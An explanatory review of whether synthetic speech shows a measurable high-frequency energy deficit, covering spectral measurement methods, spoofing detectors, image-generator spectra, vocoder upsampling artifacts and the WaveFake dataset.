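# High-frequency deficits in synthetic speech as forensic evidence, and whether they survive better generators

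## Speech spectra, speech generators and how a deficit is measured

Synthetic speech is speech that a computer produces from written text or by converting one person's recorded voice into another's. Neural networks became the dominant method after Google introduced WaveNet in 2016, and their output now often passes for a recording of a real person. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) cites an experiment with clones from a commercial system in which listeners correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

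Forensic examiners and the builders of automatic detectors therefore need traces that the ear misses, and the spectrum is an obvious place to look. Guidance on digital audio from SWGDE (2018), an American working group on digital evidence, lists long-term spectral analysis alongside checks of file structure and mains hum. One proposed trace of synthetic speech is a high-frequency deficit, meaning that generated speech has less energy on average than comparable real speech in the high band. This band is roughly everything above 4 kHz, though some studies draw the line elsewhere. A common explanation is that generators learn to copy a voice and neglect the noise around it. Whether the deficit exists depends partly on what one measures, and published measurements disagree even on whether synthetic speech has less high-band energy or more.

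### Sampling, spectra and decibels

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, each giving the air pressure at the microphone at one instant. The sampling rate is the number of samples per second. Recording a tone takes at least two samples per cycle, so a recording can hold only frequencies below half its sampling rate, which is called the Nyquist limit. Audio sampled at 8 kHz stops at 4 kHz, audio sampled at 16 kHz stops at 8 kHz, and audio sampled at the CD rate of 44.1 kHz stops at 22.05 kHz. Converting a file to a higher rate does not restore the missing frequencies, so an 8 kHz recording saved as a 16 kHz file is still empty above 4 kHz.

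A band limit is a frequency above which a recording holds almost no energy. The sampling rate can cause one, but lossy compression can also remove the highest frequencies to save space, and a speech generator may not produce them at all.

To see which frequencies a recording holds at each moment, researchers use the short-time Fourier transform. They cut the waveform into short overlapping frames, often 20 milliseconds long with a new frame every 10 milliseconds, and fade each frame out at its edges with a window function, which reduces the leakage of energy from one frequency into its neighbours. Then they transform each frame separately. In the notation of Aalto University's *Spectrogram and the STFT*, for a frame that starts at sample h and is N samples long:

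X(h, k) = Σ x(n + h) · w(n) · e^(−i2πkn/N), summed over n from 0 to N − 1

Here x is the waveform, w is the window and k is the index of the frequency bin. Bin k lies at k times the sampling rate divided by N. At 16 kHz, a 20-millisecond frame has N = 320 samples, so the bins are 50 Hz apart and 80 of them lie above 4 kHz. The squared magnitude |X|² is the energy in a bin, and a spectrogram plots these energies over time and frequency.

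Energies in speech span a huge range, so spectrograms normally show them in decibels, calculated as 10 · log₁₀ of the energy or, equivalently, 20 · log₁₀ of the magnitude. A difference of 10 dB is a factor of ten in energy, 20 dB is a factor of a hundred, and 3 dB is very nearly a factor of two.

Speech generators mostly work with a compressed version of the frequency axis. Human hearing separates low frequencies more finely than high ones, and the mel scale approximates this. A frequency of f hertz has the mel value

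m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f / 700)

By this formula, 1,000 Hz is 1,000 mels, 4,000 Hz is about 2,146 and 8,000 Hz is about 2,840. The upper half of the spectrum in a 16 kHz recording, from 4 to 8 kHz, therefore takes up about a quarter of the mel scale. A mel spectrogram sums the ordinary bins through triangular filters spaced evenly on this scale. If it has 80 bands between 0 and 8 kHz, about 60 cover the lower half and about 20 cover the upper half.

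### What real speech contains above 4 kHz

Speech contains energy far above 4 kHz, up to 20 kHz or more according to *The perceptual significance of high-frequency energy in the human voice*, a review of the phonetic literature by Monson, Hunter and colleagues (2014). Above 5 kHz, the spectrum is typically 20 to 40 dB below its low-frequency part. One of the reviewed studies measured 15 talkers and found a level of 47 dB between 5.7 and 22 kHz, compared with 62 dB for the speech as a whole, so the high frequencies carried about 3% of the energy.

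Much of this energy comes from fricatives, consonants such as "s" and "f" that a speaker makes by forcing air through a narrow gap. In another study in the same review, "s" and "z" peaked on average at 7.5 kHz for women and 6.2 kHz for men. Jacewicz, Alexander and Fox (2023), in *Extended High Frequency in Hearing and Speech*, report a higher mean peak in newer recordings, 9.4 kHz for the "s" of six women. On average, levels stayed within 10 dB of that peak up to 13.7 kHz. Phoneticians long overlooked this energy because they sampled their recordings at 22.05 kHz or less, so their spectra ended at about 11 kHz.

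Some forensic papers wrongly treat the high frequencies as empty of speech. *Listening Between the Lines* (Salvi, Balcha and colleagues, 2024) states that the frequencies above 6 kHz "do not include any speech content". It used 16 kHz audio, in which that range runs from 6 to 8 kHz, where the average "s" has its peak. The idea has roots in early telephone research at Bell Laboratories, which found that listeners still understood about 95% of test material with everything above 4 kHz removed. Telephone networks settled on a band of 300 to 3,400 Hz. Listeners can understand speech without the higher frequencies, but those frequencies still carry speech information. In an experiment that Monson and colleagues describe, three listeners identified 44% of the consonants in syllables when they heard only the frequencies below 0.8 kHz, and 75% when they also heard those above 8 kHz.

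A fake with too little energy above 6 kHz may have weak "s" sounds, or it may lack background noise. The total energy in that band does not distinguish the two causes, but measuring fricatives and pauses separately would.

Breath noise also adds to the high band, though less than one might expect. Werner, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *Acoustics of Breath Noises in Human Speech*, analysed 2,641 audible inhalations by 134 speakers. The level fell as frequency rose, and the men's spectra had hardly any peaks above 4.5 kHz (the women's recordings were unusable above that frequency). Breathy speech, by contrast, raises the level above 6 kHz during vowels.

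Part of any recording is uncorrelated noise, which can't be predicted from the text, the speaker or the speech itself. This hiss comes from the room, the microphone and the electronics, and it sets the noise floor, the steady background level of a recording when nobody speaks. Because speech is weak at high frequencies, noise makes up a larger share of the signal there.

High-frequency energy also varies between genuine recordings. In one international comparison, women's levels above 5.7 kHz were on average 2 to 3 dB higher than men's, and louder speech has more high-frequency energy than soft speech. High frequencies also leave the mouth in a narrower beam than low ones, so moving the microphone more than about 30 degrees to the side changes their level noticeably. A deficit of a few decibels is therefore weak evidence of synthesis unless the real speech used for comparison comes from similar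 speakers and a similar recording set-up.

### Full text-to-speech and copy synthesis

A typical text-to-speech system has two stages. An acoustic model turns the text into an intermediate description of the sound, often a mel spectrogram, and a vocoder turns that description into a waveform. Sun and colleagues also describe newer systems. Some replace the spectrogram with the output of a neural codec, a network that compresses audio into discrete codes or compact vectors and then decodes it. Others, such as VITS, merge both stages into one network. Systems that clone a voice or convert one voice into another also usually end in a vocoder or similar decoder.

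The vocoder has to fill in detail that the mel spectrogram leaves out. A mel spectrogram doesn't record phase, which is where each wave is in its cycle. It also has lower resolution at high frequencies. With the figures above, about 20 mel bands cover the 80 bins between 4 and 8 kHz, while about 60 cover the 80 bins below 4 kHz. The vocoder estimates how energy is spread within each wide upper band from what it learned in training.

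Researchers can study the vocoder alone by copy synthesis. They compute the mel spectrogram of a real recording and pass it to the vocoder, which generates a synthetic version with the same words and timing and nearly the same voice. Frank and Schönherr (2021) made most of the *WaveFake* dataset this way and added a smaller set of new sentences from a full text-to-speech system.

Copy synthesis gives each real recording a synthetic twin, so their spectra can be subtracted bin by bin, which cancels out the speaker, the text and the microphone. Any remaining difference comes from the vocoder or from the limits of its input. But the vocoder receives a spectrogram of real speech, which is better than any it would get from an acoustic model, so copy synthesis can miss faults that arise earlier in the chain. Full text-to-speech includes those faults, but its clips have no real twins, so one can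 compare only averages over many clips. A difference in the choice of sentences, such as more "s" sounds or longer pauses, can then look like a fault of the generator.

### Measures with and without a sign

The most direct measure is the mean log spectrum: for each frequency bin, convert the energy in every frame to decibels and average over the frames. Subtracting the real value from the fake one gives a signed difference,

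D(k) = L_fake(k) − L_real(k)

where L(k) is the mean level in bin k. A negative D is a deficit and a positive D is a surplus.

The measured deficit depends on whether conversion to decibels comes before or after averaging. Suppose a frequency bin holds 40 dB during an "s" and 0 dB during a pause of equal length. Averaging the decibels gives 20 dB. Averaging the energies and then converting gives 37 dB, because the "s" contributes almost all the energy. A generator that produces normal consonants but pauses that are too clean will show a large deficit by the first method and almost none by the second.

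A second family of measures boils the spectrum down to one number. The high-band ratio divides the energy above a chosen frequency by the total energy. Clinicians have used it to recognise breathy voices: for a sustained "a", Monson and colleagues report a proposed cut-off of −30 dB for the share above 6 kHz. The ratio does not change when somebody turns up the volume, whereas D does unless the clips have the same loudness. But the ratio also falls when a fake merely has too much energy in the bass. The spectral centroid, the average frequency weighted by magnitude, has the same weakness:

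C = Σ f(k) · |X(k)| / Σ |X(k)|

It summarizes a single sound well, but in running speech the strong low frequencies dominate the sum, so it describes a faint band poorly.

Many studies report the root-mean-square difference in a band, which is the square root of the average squared difference across its bins. Squaring removes the sign of each difference. The invented example below gives levels in dB at four frequencies for one real clip and three fakes.

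| | 4.5 kHz | 5.5 kHz | 6.5 kHz | 7.5 kHz | Mean signed difference | Root-mean-square difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 30 | 28 | 24 | 20 | | |
| Fake A | 27 | 25 | 21 | 17 | −3 dB | 3 dB |
| Fake B | 33 | 31 | 27 | 23 | +3 dB | 3 dB |
| Fake C | 33 | 25 | 27 | 17 | 0 dB | 3 dB |

Fake A has half the high-band energy of the real clip and fake B has twice as much, yet both have the same root-mean-square difference from the real clip. A study that reports only this figure therefore shows that the fakes differ from real speech in the high band, but not that they have a deficit. Fake C's mean signed difference in decibels is zero, but its summed energy is 1.6 dB above the real clip's because its loudest bin went up. Whether a fake shows a surplus can thus depend on which of two reasonable measures a study uses.

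### Lower level, band limit, spikes and missing texture

"Artefacts at high frequencies" can mean four things, and only some of them involve a loss of energy.

In the deficit proper, the fake has roughly the right spectral shape throughout the high band but less energy than real speech, so D is moderately negative over a wide range of frequencies.

With a band limit, the spectrum looks normal up to some frequency and then drops sharply. The difference above that edge can reach tens of decibels, enough to dominate any average over the band. A band limit is also little help in determining how speech was made, since genuine files have band limits too. *Temporal Variability and Multi-Viewed Self-Supervised Representations to Tackle the ASVspoof5 Deepfake Challenge* (2024) documents missing upper frequencies in clips from the evaluation data of ASVspoof 5, a public detection contest, and gives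 a codec or resampling as the possible cause. If the real recordings cut off at a lower frequency than the fakes, the fakes will show a surplus of high-frequency energy.

Spectral spikes are narrow peaks at regularly spaced frequencies, which appear in a spectrogram as thin horizontal lines. Frank and Schönherr saw a repeating horizontal pattern of this kind in the output of two vocoders, MelGAN and WaveGlow. Because spikes add energy, they can offset a deficit in the same clip, and a measurement over a wide band may then show no net difference.

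Missing texture is the hardest to see in an average. Real hiss varies in level from frame to frame and from bin to bin. A network trained to minimise its average error tends to produce spectra close to the average, which is smooth. Sun and colleagues describe this over-smoothing as the main weakness of the statistical synthesizers that preceded neural ones. The mean level can be right while the variation around it is too small, so a test for missing texture has to measure the variation.

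These faults can come from different parts of a generator. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) uses a separate small detector for each fault. It links over-smoothed spectra to the acoustic models of statistical synthesizers, and added resonances, which it calls tonal artefacts, to neural vocoders.

### Error rates of detectors

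Most studies of the high band train a detector and report how well it works instead of publishing spectra. They usually test it on a mix of fake and bona fide (genuine human) speech clips. The detector gives each clip a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which a clip counts as fake. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more fakes.

At one particular threshold, the detector misses the same percentage of fakes as it wrongly flags of genuine clips. Researchers call that percentage the equal error rate (EER). The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine clip. For example, a detector might give four fakes scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and four genuine clips scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, it misses one fake in four and wrongly flags one genuine clip in four, so the EER is 25%. The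 fake scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs of a fake and a genuine clip, so the AUC is 0.81. Random guessing gives an EER of 50% and an AUC of 0.5.

Detectors sometimes also do worse than guessing, which is informative when the cue has a direction. A detector that treats weak high frequencies as a sign of a fake will rate fake A in the table as more likely to be fake than the real clip, but fake B as less likely. On a test set full of fakes like B, its AUC will fall below 0.5.

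## 2015 to 2021: first signs in the high band, and how early vocoders distort it

The search for traces in the high band began with efforts to secure voice log-ins. Automatic speaker verification recognises people by their voices, and an attacker can try to fool it with synthetic or converted speech, which is known as spoofing. The ASVspoof contests, which began in 2015, gave researchers shared recordings for comparing detectors. By 2021 several groups had found that the upper part of the spectrum helps to expose fakes, but their evidence consisted of error rates, which do not show whether the fakes had too little energy in that band or too much.

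### Spoofing detectors and the upper bands

Detectors of that period often described each short frame of sound by its cepstral coefficients. To compute them, software adds up the energy in each of M overlapping filters, takes the logarithm of each sum and applies a cosine transform:

c(q) = Σ log E(m) · cos[q(m − ½)π / M], summed over m from 1 to M

Here E(m) is the energy in filter m, and each value of q gives one coefficient. The variants differ in filter spacing. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), the usual choice in speech and speaker recognition, follow the mel scale. Linear-frequency coefficients (LFCCs) use evenly spaced filters, and inverted-mel coefficients flip the mel scale so that the narrowest filters are at the highest frequencies. With 20 filters on 16 kHz audio, about 5 mel filters lie above 4 kHz, compared with 10 linear and 15 inverted ones.

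Sahidullah, Kinnunen and Hanilçi (2015), in *A comparison of features for synthetic speech detection*, tested many features on the first ASVspoof database, which holds speech from 106 people and ten attacks, five of which appear only in the test data. The most useful features described the high-frequency region, the way the spectrum changes over time, or fine detail within narrow bands. Todisco, Delgado and Evans (2017), in *Constant Q Cepstral Coefficients*, report that the best LFCC detector from that comparison had an average EER of 0.11% on the five attacks in its training data and 1.67% on the five new ones. The contest winner had scored 0.41% and 2.01%. Nearly all of the 1.67% came from one attack, a synthesizer that joins snippets of recorded speech, on which the detector's EER was 8.2%. Its EER was less than 0.2% on each of the other four new attacks.

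Todisco and colleagues argue that moving filters away from the mel scale helps because an attacker has to match the features that the verification system checks, and these are often mel-based. A synthesizer built around those features will reproduce them well, so a detector is more likely to succeed with features that the attacker did not imitate. On this argument, the high band exposes fakes because synthesizers describe it coarsely, which is a different flaw from making it too quiet.

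The best LFCC detector could not have picked up a constant deficit, because it used only delta and acceleration coefficients. These describe how the cepstral coefficients change from frame to frame and how quickly that change varies. If a synthesizer makes one band 3 dB too quiet throughout, the error becomes the same added constant in every frame after the logarithm, and subtracting one frame from another removes it. The detector could pick up only errors that vary over time, such as pauses that are too clean or transitions that are too smooth. In their own experiments on the 2015 development data, Todisco and colleagues got an EER of 0.39% from static coefficients alone and 0.05% from acceleration coefficients alone.

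In *An explainability study of the constant Q cepstral coefficient spoofing countermeasure*, Tak, Patino and colleagues (2020) tested which frequencies expose particular attacks. They filtered the ASVspoof 2019 audio to different bands, moving the lower and upper edges in steps of 400 Hz, and retrained the detector for each band. They covered six of the contest's 13 test attacks. For three of the six, A07, A16 and A19, the band between 7.6 and 8 kHz was enough for an EER near zero. An LFCC detector using the whole spectrum did much worse on the same three attacks, with EERs of 12.9%, 6.3% and 13.9%, because the cosine transform mixes the energies of all the filters into every coefficient, and only about one of the 20 linear filters lies in that band. The traces of A13 and A14 were at low frequencies, and those of A17 were spread over most of the spectrum.

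Even the narrow band at the top of the spectrum is poor evidence for a deficit. Preliminary checks by Tak and colleagues suggested that the high-frequency traces were "nothing more than band-limiting effects" of the spoofing software or its training data. The design of the attacks supports this reading. A16 joins pieces of recorded speech and A19 filters a human recording, so a neural vocoder cannot have caused the traces in either.

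In *Spoofing Attack Detection using the Non-linear Fusion of Sub-band Classifiers*, the same group (Tak, Patino and colleagues, 2020) then built a separate detector for each of the six attacks in the training and development data. They assigned A04 a band from 3.2 to 8 kHz, A06 one from 3.6 to 8 kHz, and A05 one from almost zero to 4.8 kHz. The bands for the other three lay between 2 and 6.4 kHz, but the method makes such mid-range results likely because it takes a weighted average over all the bands tested. An attack equally detectable in every band would be assigned roughly 2.7 to 5.3 kHz.

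Finer resolution across the whole spectrum helped more than any choice of band. When Tak and colleagues raised the number of linear filters from 20 to 70 and lengthened the analysis window, the EER on the test attacks fell from 8.1% to 3.5%. Combining this detector with the six band-specific ones lowered the EER only slightly more, to 2.9%.

Gao, Vuong and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Spoofing Detection Inspired from Audio Generation Artifacts*, compared the two ends of the spectrum more directly. Their detector used slow patterns in the mel spectrogram, such as ripples that repeat over time or across frequency bands. It did better with the upper section of the spectrogram than with the lower one, and best with both. The high frequencies in these datasets therefore held useful information, at least some of it in texture rather than level, but the rest of the spectrum still helped detection.

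### The dispute over generated images

Researchers working on generated images were meanwhile arguing over whether neural networks can reproduce high frequencies at all. Frequency in an image is how quickly brightness changes from pixel to pixel, so high frequencies carry fine detail and sharp edges. Many of the image generators under debate were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to fool a second network, the discriminator. Several early neural vocoders, including MelGAN, are trained the same way.

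Dzanic, Shah and Witherden (2019), in *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images*, examined five generators. They averaged each image's spectrum over all directions and fitted a curve to the top quarter of the frequency range:

c(k) ≈ b₁ · (k / k_T)^b₂

k is the frequency, k_T marks the start of the top quarter, b₁ is the magnitude of the spectrum there, and b₂ is its slope. In real images b₂ was initially about −4, so a 10% rise in frequency cut the magnitude by about a third. In images from four of the five generators, the same rise cut it by less than a tenth. StyleGAN2 was the exception, and its spectrum also flattened closer to the upper limit.

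A simple classifier using only b₁ and b₂ separated real from generated images with 99.2% accuracy. Saving the images as JPEG files at 85% quality reduced its accuracy to 83.9%, because compression discards fine detail and makes the spectra more alike.

A spectrum that falls too slowly has relatively too much energy at the highest frequencies, which is the opposite of a deficit. The overall amount of high-frequency content also differed between generators. VQ-VAE2 produced notably little, which Dzanic and colleagues tentatively attributed to its model family's tendency to blur. The "shared shortcoming" was only that the generators' spectra all had the wrong slope.

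Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, traced the problem to upsampling, the step in which a network enlarges a small internal image. They shrank images to half their size and trained a small network to restore them, using two kinds of upsampling. Transposed convolution inserts zeros between the existing pixels, then applies a learned filter. Interpolation fills the gaps using neighbouring pixels, then applies a learned filter. Transposed convolution added a lot of high-frequency noise, while interpolation left too little high-frequency detail. On public collections of face images, a simple classifier could use the resulting distortions to recognise fakes with up to 100% accuracy.

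Durall and colleagues also tried to correct the distortion by adding a term to the training objective that penalised errors in the spectrum. One learned filter of 3 × 3 pixels could not correct it, however heavily they weighted the penalty, but three layers of 5 × 5 filters reduced it greatly.

Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, disputed the conclusion that such failures are built into these networks. They reasoned that the last upsampling step should matter most, because the highest frequencies can exist only at full resolution, so they changed only that step in three GANs. For each GAN they tested the original and 12 modified versions, which differed in how they filled the gaps between pixels, the size of the filters and the number of filter layers. Across the 39 experiments, all 15 versions with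 inserted zeros got the high frequencies wrong, while 22 of the 24 with interpolation roughly matched the real spectrum. Image quality stayed comparable by the usual automatic score.

They then trained the detector of Dzanic and colleagues on images from the original GANs and applied it to the modified ones. With a single 5 × 5 filter in the last step, it caught these shares of the fakes:

| Last upsampling step | DCGAN | LSGAN | WGAN-GP |
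|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted zeros | 84.8% | 88.2% | 99.8% |
| Nearest-neighbour interpolation | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Bilinear interpolation | 0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Detection fell sharply, but the detector had seen no images from the interpolating versions during training. The experiment therefore shows that a detector trained on one upsampling method can fail on another, but not whether a retrained detector would find some new trace. Chandrasegaran and colleagues also judged the match between spectra by eye, because there was no agreed measure for it. The fix was only partly successful in StarGAN, which alters existing photographs. Nearest-neighbour interpolation still distorted the high frequencies there, and the detector caught 52% of the images, whereas it caught none with bilinear interpolation. The researchers claimed only to have found counterexamples, which are enough to show that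 the high-frequency distortion is not inevitable.

These results do not automatically apply to speech, because images have different spectra and a vocoder receives a detailed description of the sound it should produce. But vocoders use the same kinds of upsampling layer and have additional weaknesses at high frequencies.

### Coarse input at the top of the spectrum

A vocoder that produces audio at 22,050 Hz might work from 80 mel bands between 0 and 11,025 Hz. The mel formula makes the lowest band about 50 Hz wide and the highest about 790 Hz. A Fourier transform over 1,024 samples has about 36 bins within that top band, and the mel spectrogram replaces them with a single number.

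The energy value for each coarse band still records the band's overall level. A vocoder that matches this total produces no deficit, even if it distributes the energy wrongly within the band. Coarse bands should therefore cause faulty texture, and the error can even look like a surplus. Suppose two neighbouring bins have energies of 19 and 1 in the real recording, and the vocoder gives each of them 10. The total is 20 in both cases, but the real pair averages 6.4 dB and the smoothed pair 10 dB, so the mean log spectrum of the fake is 3.6 dB too high although no energy has been added.

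Some published vocoder configurations stop the mel spectrogram at 8 kHz, even when the output runs up to 11,025 Hz. The vocoder then gets no direct input for more than a quarter of the output's frequency range. That range includes the region around 9.4 kHz where Jacewicz and colleagues found the average peak of women's "s".

The vocoder has to infer the sound above 8 kHz from the sound below it. This may work reasonably well for an "s", which is also strong between 5 and 8 kHz, because the network can learn what usually accompanies that lower part. Background hiss is harder to infer. The hiss below 8 kHz gives some guidance, but microphones and compression can change the top of the spectrum without leaving much trace further down. In such cases the best guess is whatever was typical of the training recordings.

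The sign of the error therefore depends on the recording. If a clip has more noise above 8 kHz than the training data usually had, its generated copy should show a deficit there. If the original file has a band limit at 8 kHz, the vocoder may fill the empty range and produce a surplus. The two kinds of error could largely cancel when averaged over many clips that resemble the training data. A cut-off in the input also need not appear in the output, because the network can generate frequencies that its input never described.

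### Copies and tones from upsampling

A mel spectrogram has far fewer frames than the waveform has samples. If a new frame starts every 256 samples at 22,050 Hz, there are 86.1 frames per second, and the vocoder has to turn each one into 256 samples. MelGAN does this in four upsampling steps, which multiply the rate by 8, 8, 2 and 2. *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis* (Pons, Pascual and colleagues, 2020) describes the artifacts that such steps can introduce.

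One problem is that upsampling copies the spectrum. Take a signal a with N samples and insert a zero after each of them. The zeros contribute nothing to the Fourier transform, so only the original samples remain, now at even positions:

A_up(k) = Σ a(j) · e^(−i2πk·2j/(2N)) = Σ a(j) · e^(−i2πkj/N) = A(k)

The longer signal has 2N frequency bins, but A(k) repeats after N, so the upper half of the spectrum mirrors the lower half. When the vocoder's last step raises the sampling rate from 11,025 to 22,050 Hz, a component at 1,000 Hz also appears at 10,025 Hz. Ordinary audio software removes these copies with a low-pass filter. Many networks have no such filter and rely on their learned layers to suppress or reshape the copies, although vocoder designers began adding filters in 2022.

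The network can use the mirrored copies as raw material for new high-frequency sound. However, the harmonics of a voice lie at multiples of its pitch, and the mirrored harmonics generally miss those positions. This description of mirrored audio fits the last step best, because each inner layer processes many internal signals and distorts them in between.

Transposed convolutions can also add tones that are absent from the input. They multiply each input value by the same learned filter weights. Suppose the filter is three samples long, moves three samples at a time and has the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A constant input of 1 then produces 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and so on, which is a tone with a period of three samples. Overlapping filters can cause a ripple even when all their weights are equal. For example, a filter of three ones that moves two samples at a time turns the same input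 into an output that alternates between 1 and 2.

MelGAN's filters are 16, 16, 4 and 4 samples long and move in steps of 8, 8, 2 and 2. Each length is a multiple of its step, so the overlap is constant and causes no ripple away from the ends of the clip, although unequal filter weights still cause ripple there.

According to Pons and colleagues, the tone appears at the layer's output rate divided by its upsampling factor, which is the layer's input rate. A pattern that is not a pure sine wave also has overtones, and later layers copy all of these to higher frequencies. For the chain above, this gives the following positions.

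| Step | Rate after the step | New tone at | Possible spikes above 4 kHz in the finished audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (×8) | 689 Hz | 86.1 Hz | every 86.1 Hz |
| 2 (×8) | 5,512.5 Hz | 689 Hz | every 689 Hz: 4,134, 4,823, 5,512.5 and so on up to 11,025 Hz |
| 3 (×2) | 11,025 Hz | 5,512.5 Hz | 5,512.5 Hz |
| 4 (×2) | 22,050 Hz | 11,025 Hz | 11,025 Hz |

An examiner would therefore look first at 5,512.5 Hz, where tones from three of the four steps can coincide, and then at the other multiples of 689 Hz, 10 of which lie above 4 kHz. Lines only 86 Hz apart are harder to interpret because the harmonics of a deep male voice have about the same spacing.

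Constant offsets inside the network add to these tones. Neurons often have a bias, a fixed number added to their output, and a common type of neuron sets negative values to zero, which also raises the average. An offset is a component at 0 Hz, and upsampling copies it to multiples of the old sampling rate, where the tones appear. When Pons and colleagues removed the biases and some of these neurons from Demucs, a network that separates music into instruments, the untrained network produced much weaker tones.

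Interpolation avoids the tones but weakens the high frequencies. Doubling the rate by repeating each sample multiplies the spectrum by |cos(πf/F)|, where f is the frequency and F the new sampling rate. Linear interpolation multiplies it by the square of that factor. At the vocoder's last step, repetition lowers the level by 1.5 dB at 4 kHz and 7.6 dB at 8 kHz, while linear interpolation lowers it by 3 dB and 15 dB. A filter after the interpolation can restore the level, but only if it learns to during training.

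The effect of upsampling on high-band energy depends on the method. Transposed convolutions should add spikes and unwanted copies, which raise the energy in the high band, while interpolation should make the level fall towards the top. *Upsampling layers for music source separation* (2021) also distinguishes periodic noise from attenuated bands. MelGAN uses transposed convolutions, which should produce horizontal lines like those Frank and Schönherr saw in its spectrograms. Any high-frequency deficit in its output would need another cause.

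Training can remove much of this distortion. Pons and colleagues trained large versions of Demucs that differed only in their upsampling layers, and scored how cleanly each separated the instruments. Transposed convolutions reached 5.35 dB, repetition 5.17 dB and linear interpolation 4.62 dB, so the layers with the worst artifacts before training scored slightly higher than the others after it. In informal listening, however, the trained models still produced tones, except for the interpolating versions. The tones were most noticeable in silent passages and with kinds of sound missing from the training data. If vocoders behave the same way, the pauses in a recording are the best place to look for spikes, since no speech covers them there.

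Later work suggests that more training will not always help. *dCoNNear* (2025) describes tests of an earlier network that imitates the inner ear. When the trained network received a pure 1 kHz tone, its output contained extra spectral peaks with every upsampling method tried.

In adversarial training, a discriminator may have difficulty telling an artefact from a legitimate sound, because real audio also contains steady high tones. But the artefacts always start at the same point in their cycle, so the discriminator can use that to identify synthetic audio without learning much else about speech. Pons and colleagues mention a remedy from earlier work, randomly shifting the phase inside the discriminator, but add that nobody had yet fully described how such training affects tones.

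### Do networks neglect high frequencies?

Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to fit slow variation before fast variation. If a network learns the high band last, that band may still be too weak or too smooth when training ends. Of the mechanisms discussed so far, this one would most directly cause a general deficit.

One version of the argument concerns filter size. According to Chandrasegaran and colleagues' summary, Khayatkhoei and Elgammal found that GANs have a systematic bias against high frequencies because a small filter cannot adjust one frequency without affecting its neighbours, and this dependence grows with image resolution. For example, an audio filter with three symmetric weights has only two free numbers. Once training has fixed its gain at 0 Hz and 11,025 Hz, the gain at every frequency in between is also fixed, so the filter cannot raise the gain at 9 kHz while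 leaving it unchanged at 7 kHz. Larger filters and several layers in a row allow finer control, which fits the finding of Durall and colleagues that three layers of 5 × 5 filters could repair what a single 3 × 3 filter could not.

The training objective can also make a vocoder less accurate in the high band. Suppose the high band of a recording lies 30 dB below the rest. If a vocoder is trained to minimise the squared error of the waveform, leaving out that band entirely adds an error of only about a thousandth of the signal's energy, so training does little to correct it. An objective based on decibels removes most of this imbalance, because a 3 dB error counts the same in a faint band as in a loud one.

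In results on spectral bias, "frequency" usually means how rapidly a network's output changes as its input changes. This is the same as audio frequency for a network that receives a point in time and returns the air pressure at that point. But a vocoder receives a spectrogram, and a small change in the spectrogram may require only a small change in a 9 kHz hiss. The finding that networks learn slowly varying functions first therefore does not prove that vocoders learn low-pitched sounds first.

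The image experiments also limit how much spectral bias can explain. Chandrasegaran and colleagues kept the training method and nearly the whole network unchanged, and in most cases changing the last upsampling step was enough to bring the high frequencies close to those of real images. The small network of Durall and colleagues provides stronger evidence. Its two versions learned from the same kind of image with the same squared-error objective, so if a bias against high frequencies were dominant, both should have produced too little fine detail. Only the version with interpolation did, while the one with transposed convolutions produced too much.

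## 2021: WaveFake sets generated clips beside their originals

At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2021, Frank and Schönherr of Ruhr University Bochum presented WaveFake, a dataset for which seven vocoders each copied the same 13,100 recordings. The copies differed from the originals at high frequencies, but the measurements don't show a general deficit there. Some vocoders may have produced slightly more energy in that range than real speech has.

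### Seven copies of one voice

Most of the originals come from LJSpeech, a public collection in which one woman reads from English non-fiction books. The clips last about six seconds on average, and their spectra extend to 11,025 Hz. Two of the vocoders also copied 5,000 sentences each from JSUT, a collection read by a native Japanese speaker. A full text-to-speech system ending in a vocoder produced another 16,285 new sentences. The dataset has about 118,000 generated clips, or 196 hours of speech.

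Four of the seven vocoders belong to the MelGAN family: the original MelGAN, a larger version, Full-band MelGAN, and Multi-band MelGAN, which generates several frequency bands separately and then joins them. Like MelGAN, Parallel WaveGAN and HiFi-GAN are adversarial networks. WaveGlow instead learns a reversible transformation between speech and random noise, then runs it from noise to speech.

HiFi-GAN's training also penalises differences between the mel spectrograms of the copy and the original, as Gasenzer and Wolter explain in *Towards generalizing deep-audio fake detection networks* (2023). This penalty applies directly when a mel band is too quiet, so a large deficit within the range of the mel spectrogram would be surprising.

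### Energy in each frequency bin

Frank and Schönherr averaged the energy in each frequency bin over the originals and over each vocoder's copies, then compared the averages. The differences at high frequencies were most noticeable for MelGAN and WaveGlow. *Identifying fake voice recordings*, a Ruhr-Universität Bochum press release from the same month, said that real and fake recordings "differ in the high frequencies" but did not say which had more energy there. The study plots the average differences, but its text does not state for each vocoder whether the copies had more or less energy than the originals.

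Gasenzer (2022) repeated the comparison in a bachelor's thesis at the University of Bonn and again found the largest differences in the high band, for all seven vocoders. The charts run from −10 to +10 dB, but the thesis does not specify which average was subtracted from which, so a negative bar may not indicate a deficit.

The size of the difference also depended on the transform used to measure it. Gasenzer used both the short-time Fourier transform and a wavelet transform, which analyses high frequencies in shorter stretches of time than low ones. The high-band differences were larger with wavelets for MelGAN but larger with the Fourier transform for Full-band MelGAN.

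The thesis does mention weaker high frequencies in its description of one sentence, "This was more particularly the practice in London." In MelGAN's copy, sound between 1 and 5 kHz was distorted, and sound between 5 and 11 kHz was smeared or weaker than in the original. Gasenzer saw such differences, to varying degrees, in the copies from all seven vocoders. This is the closest thing to a reported deficit, but Gasenzer judged it by eye from spectrograms of one sentence. Smearing can also make a spectrogram look weaker without any loss of energy, because it lowers the peaks and fills the gaps between them.

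Gasenzer and Wolter later averaged 2,500 one-second excerpts from each source. They found artefacts across the entire spectrum, including MelGAN's spikes. They therefore kept the low frequencies when looking for a vocoder's fingerprint, whereas earlier work on images had filtered them out.

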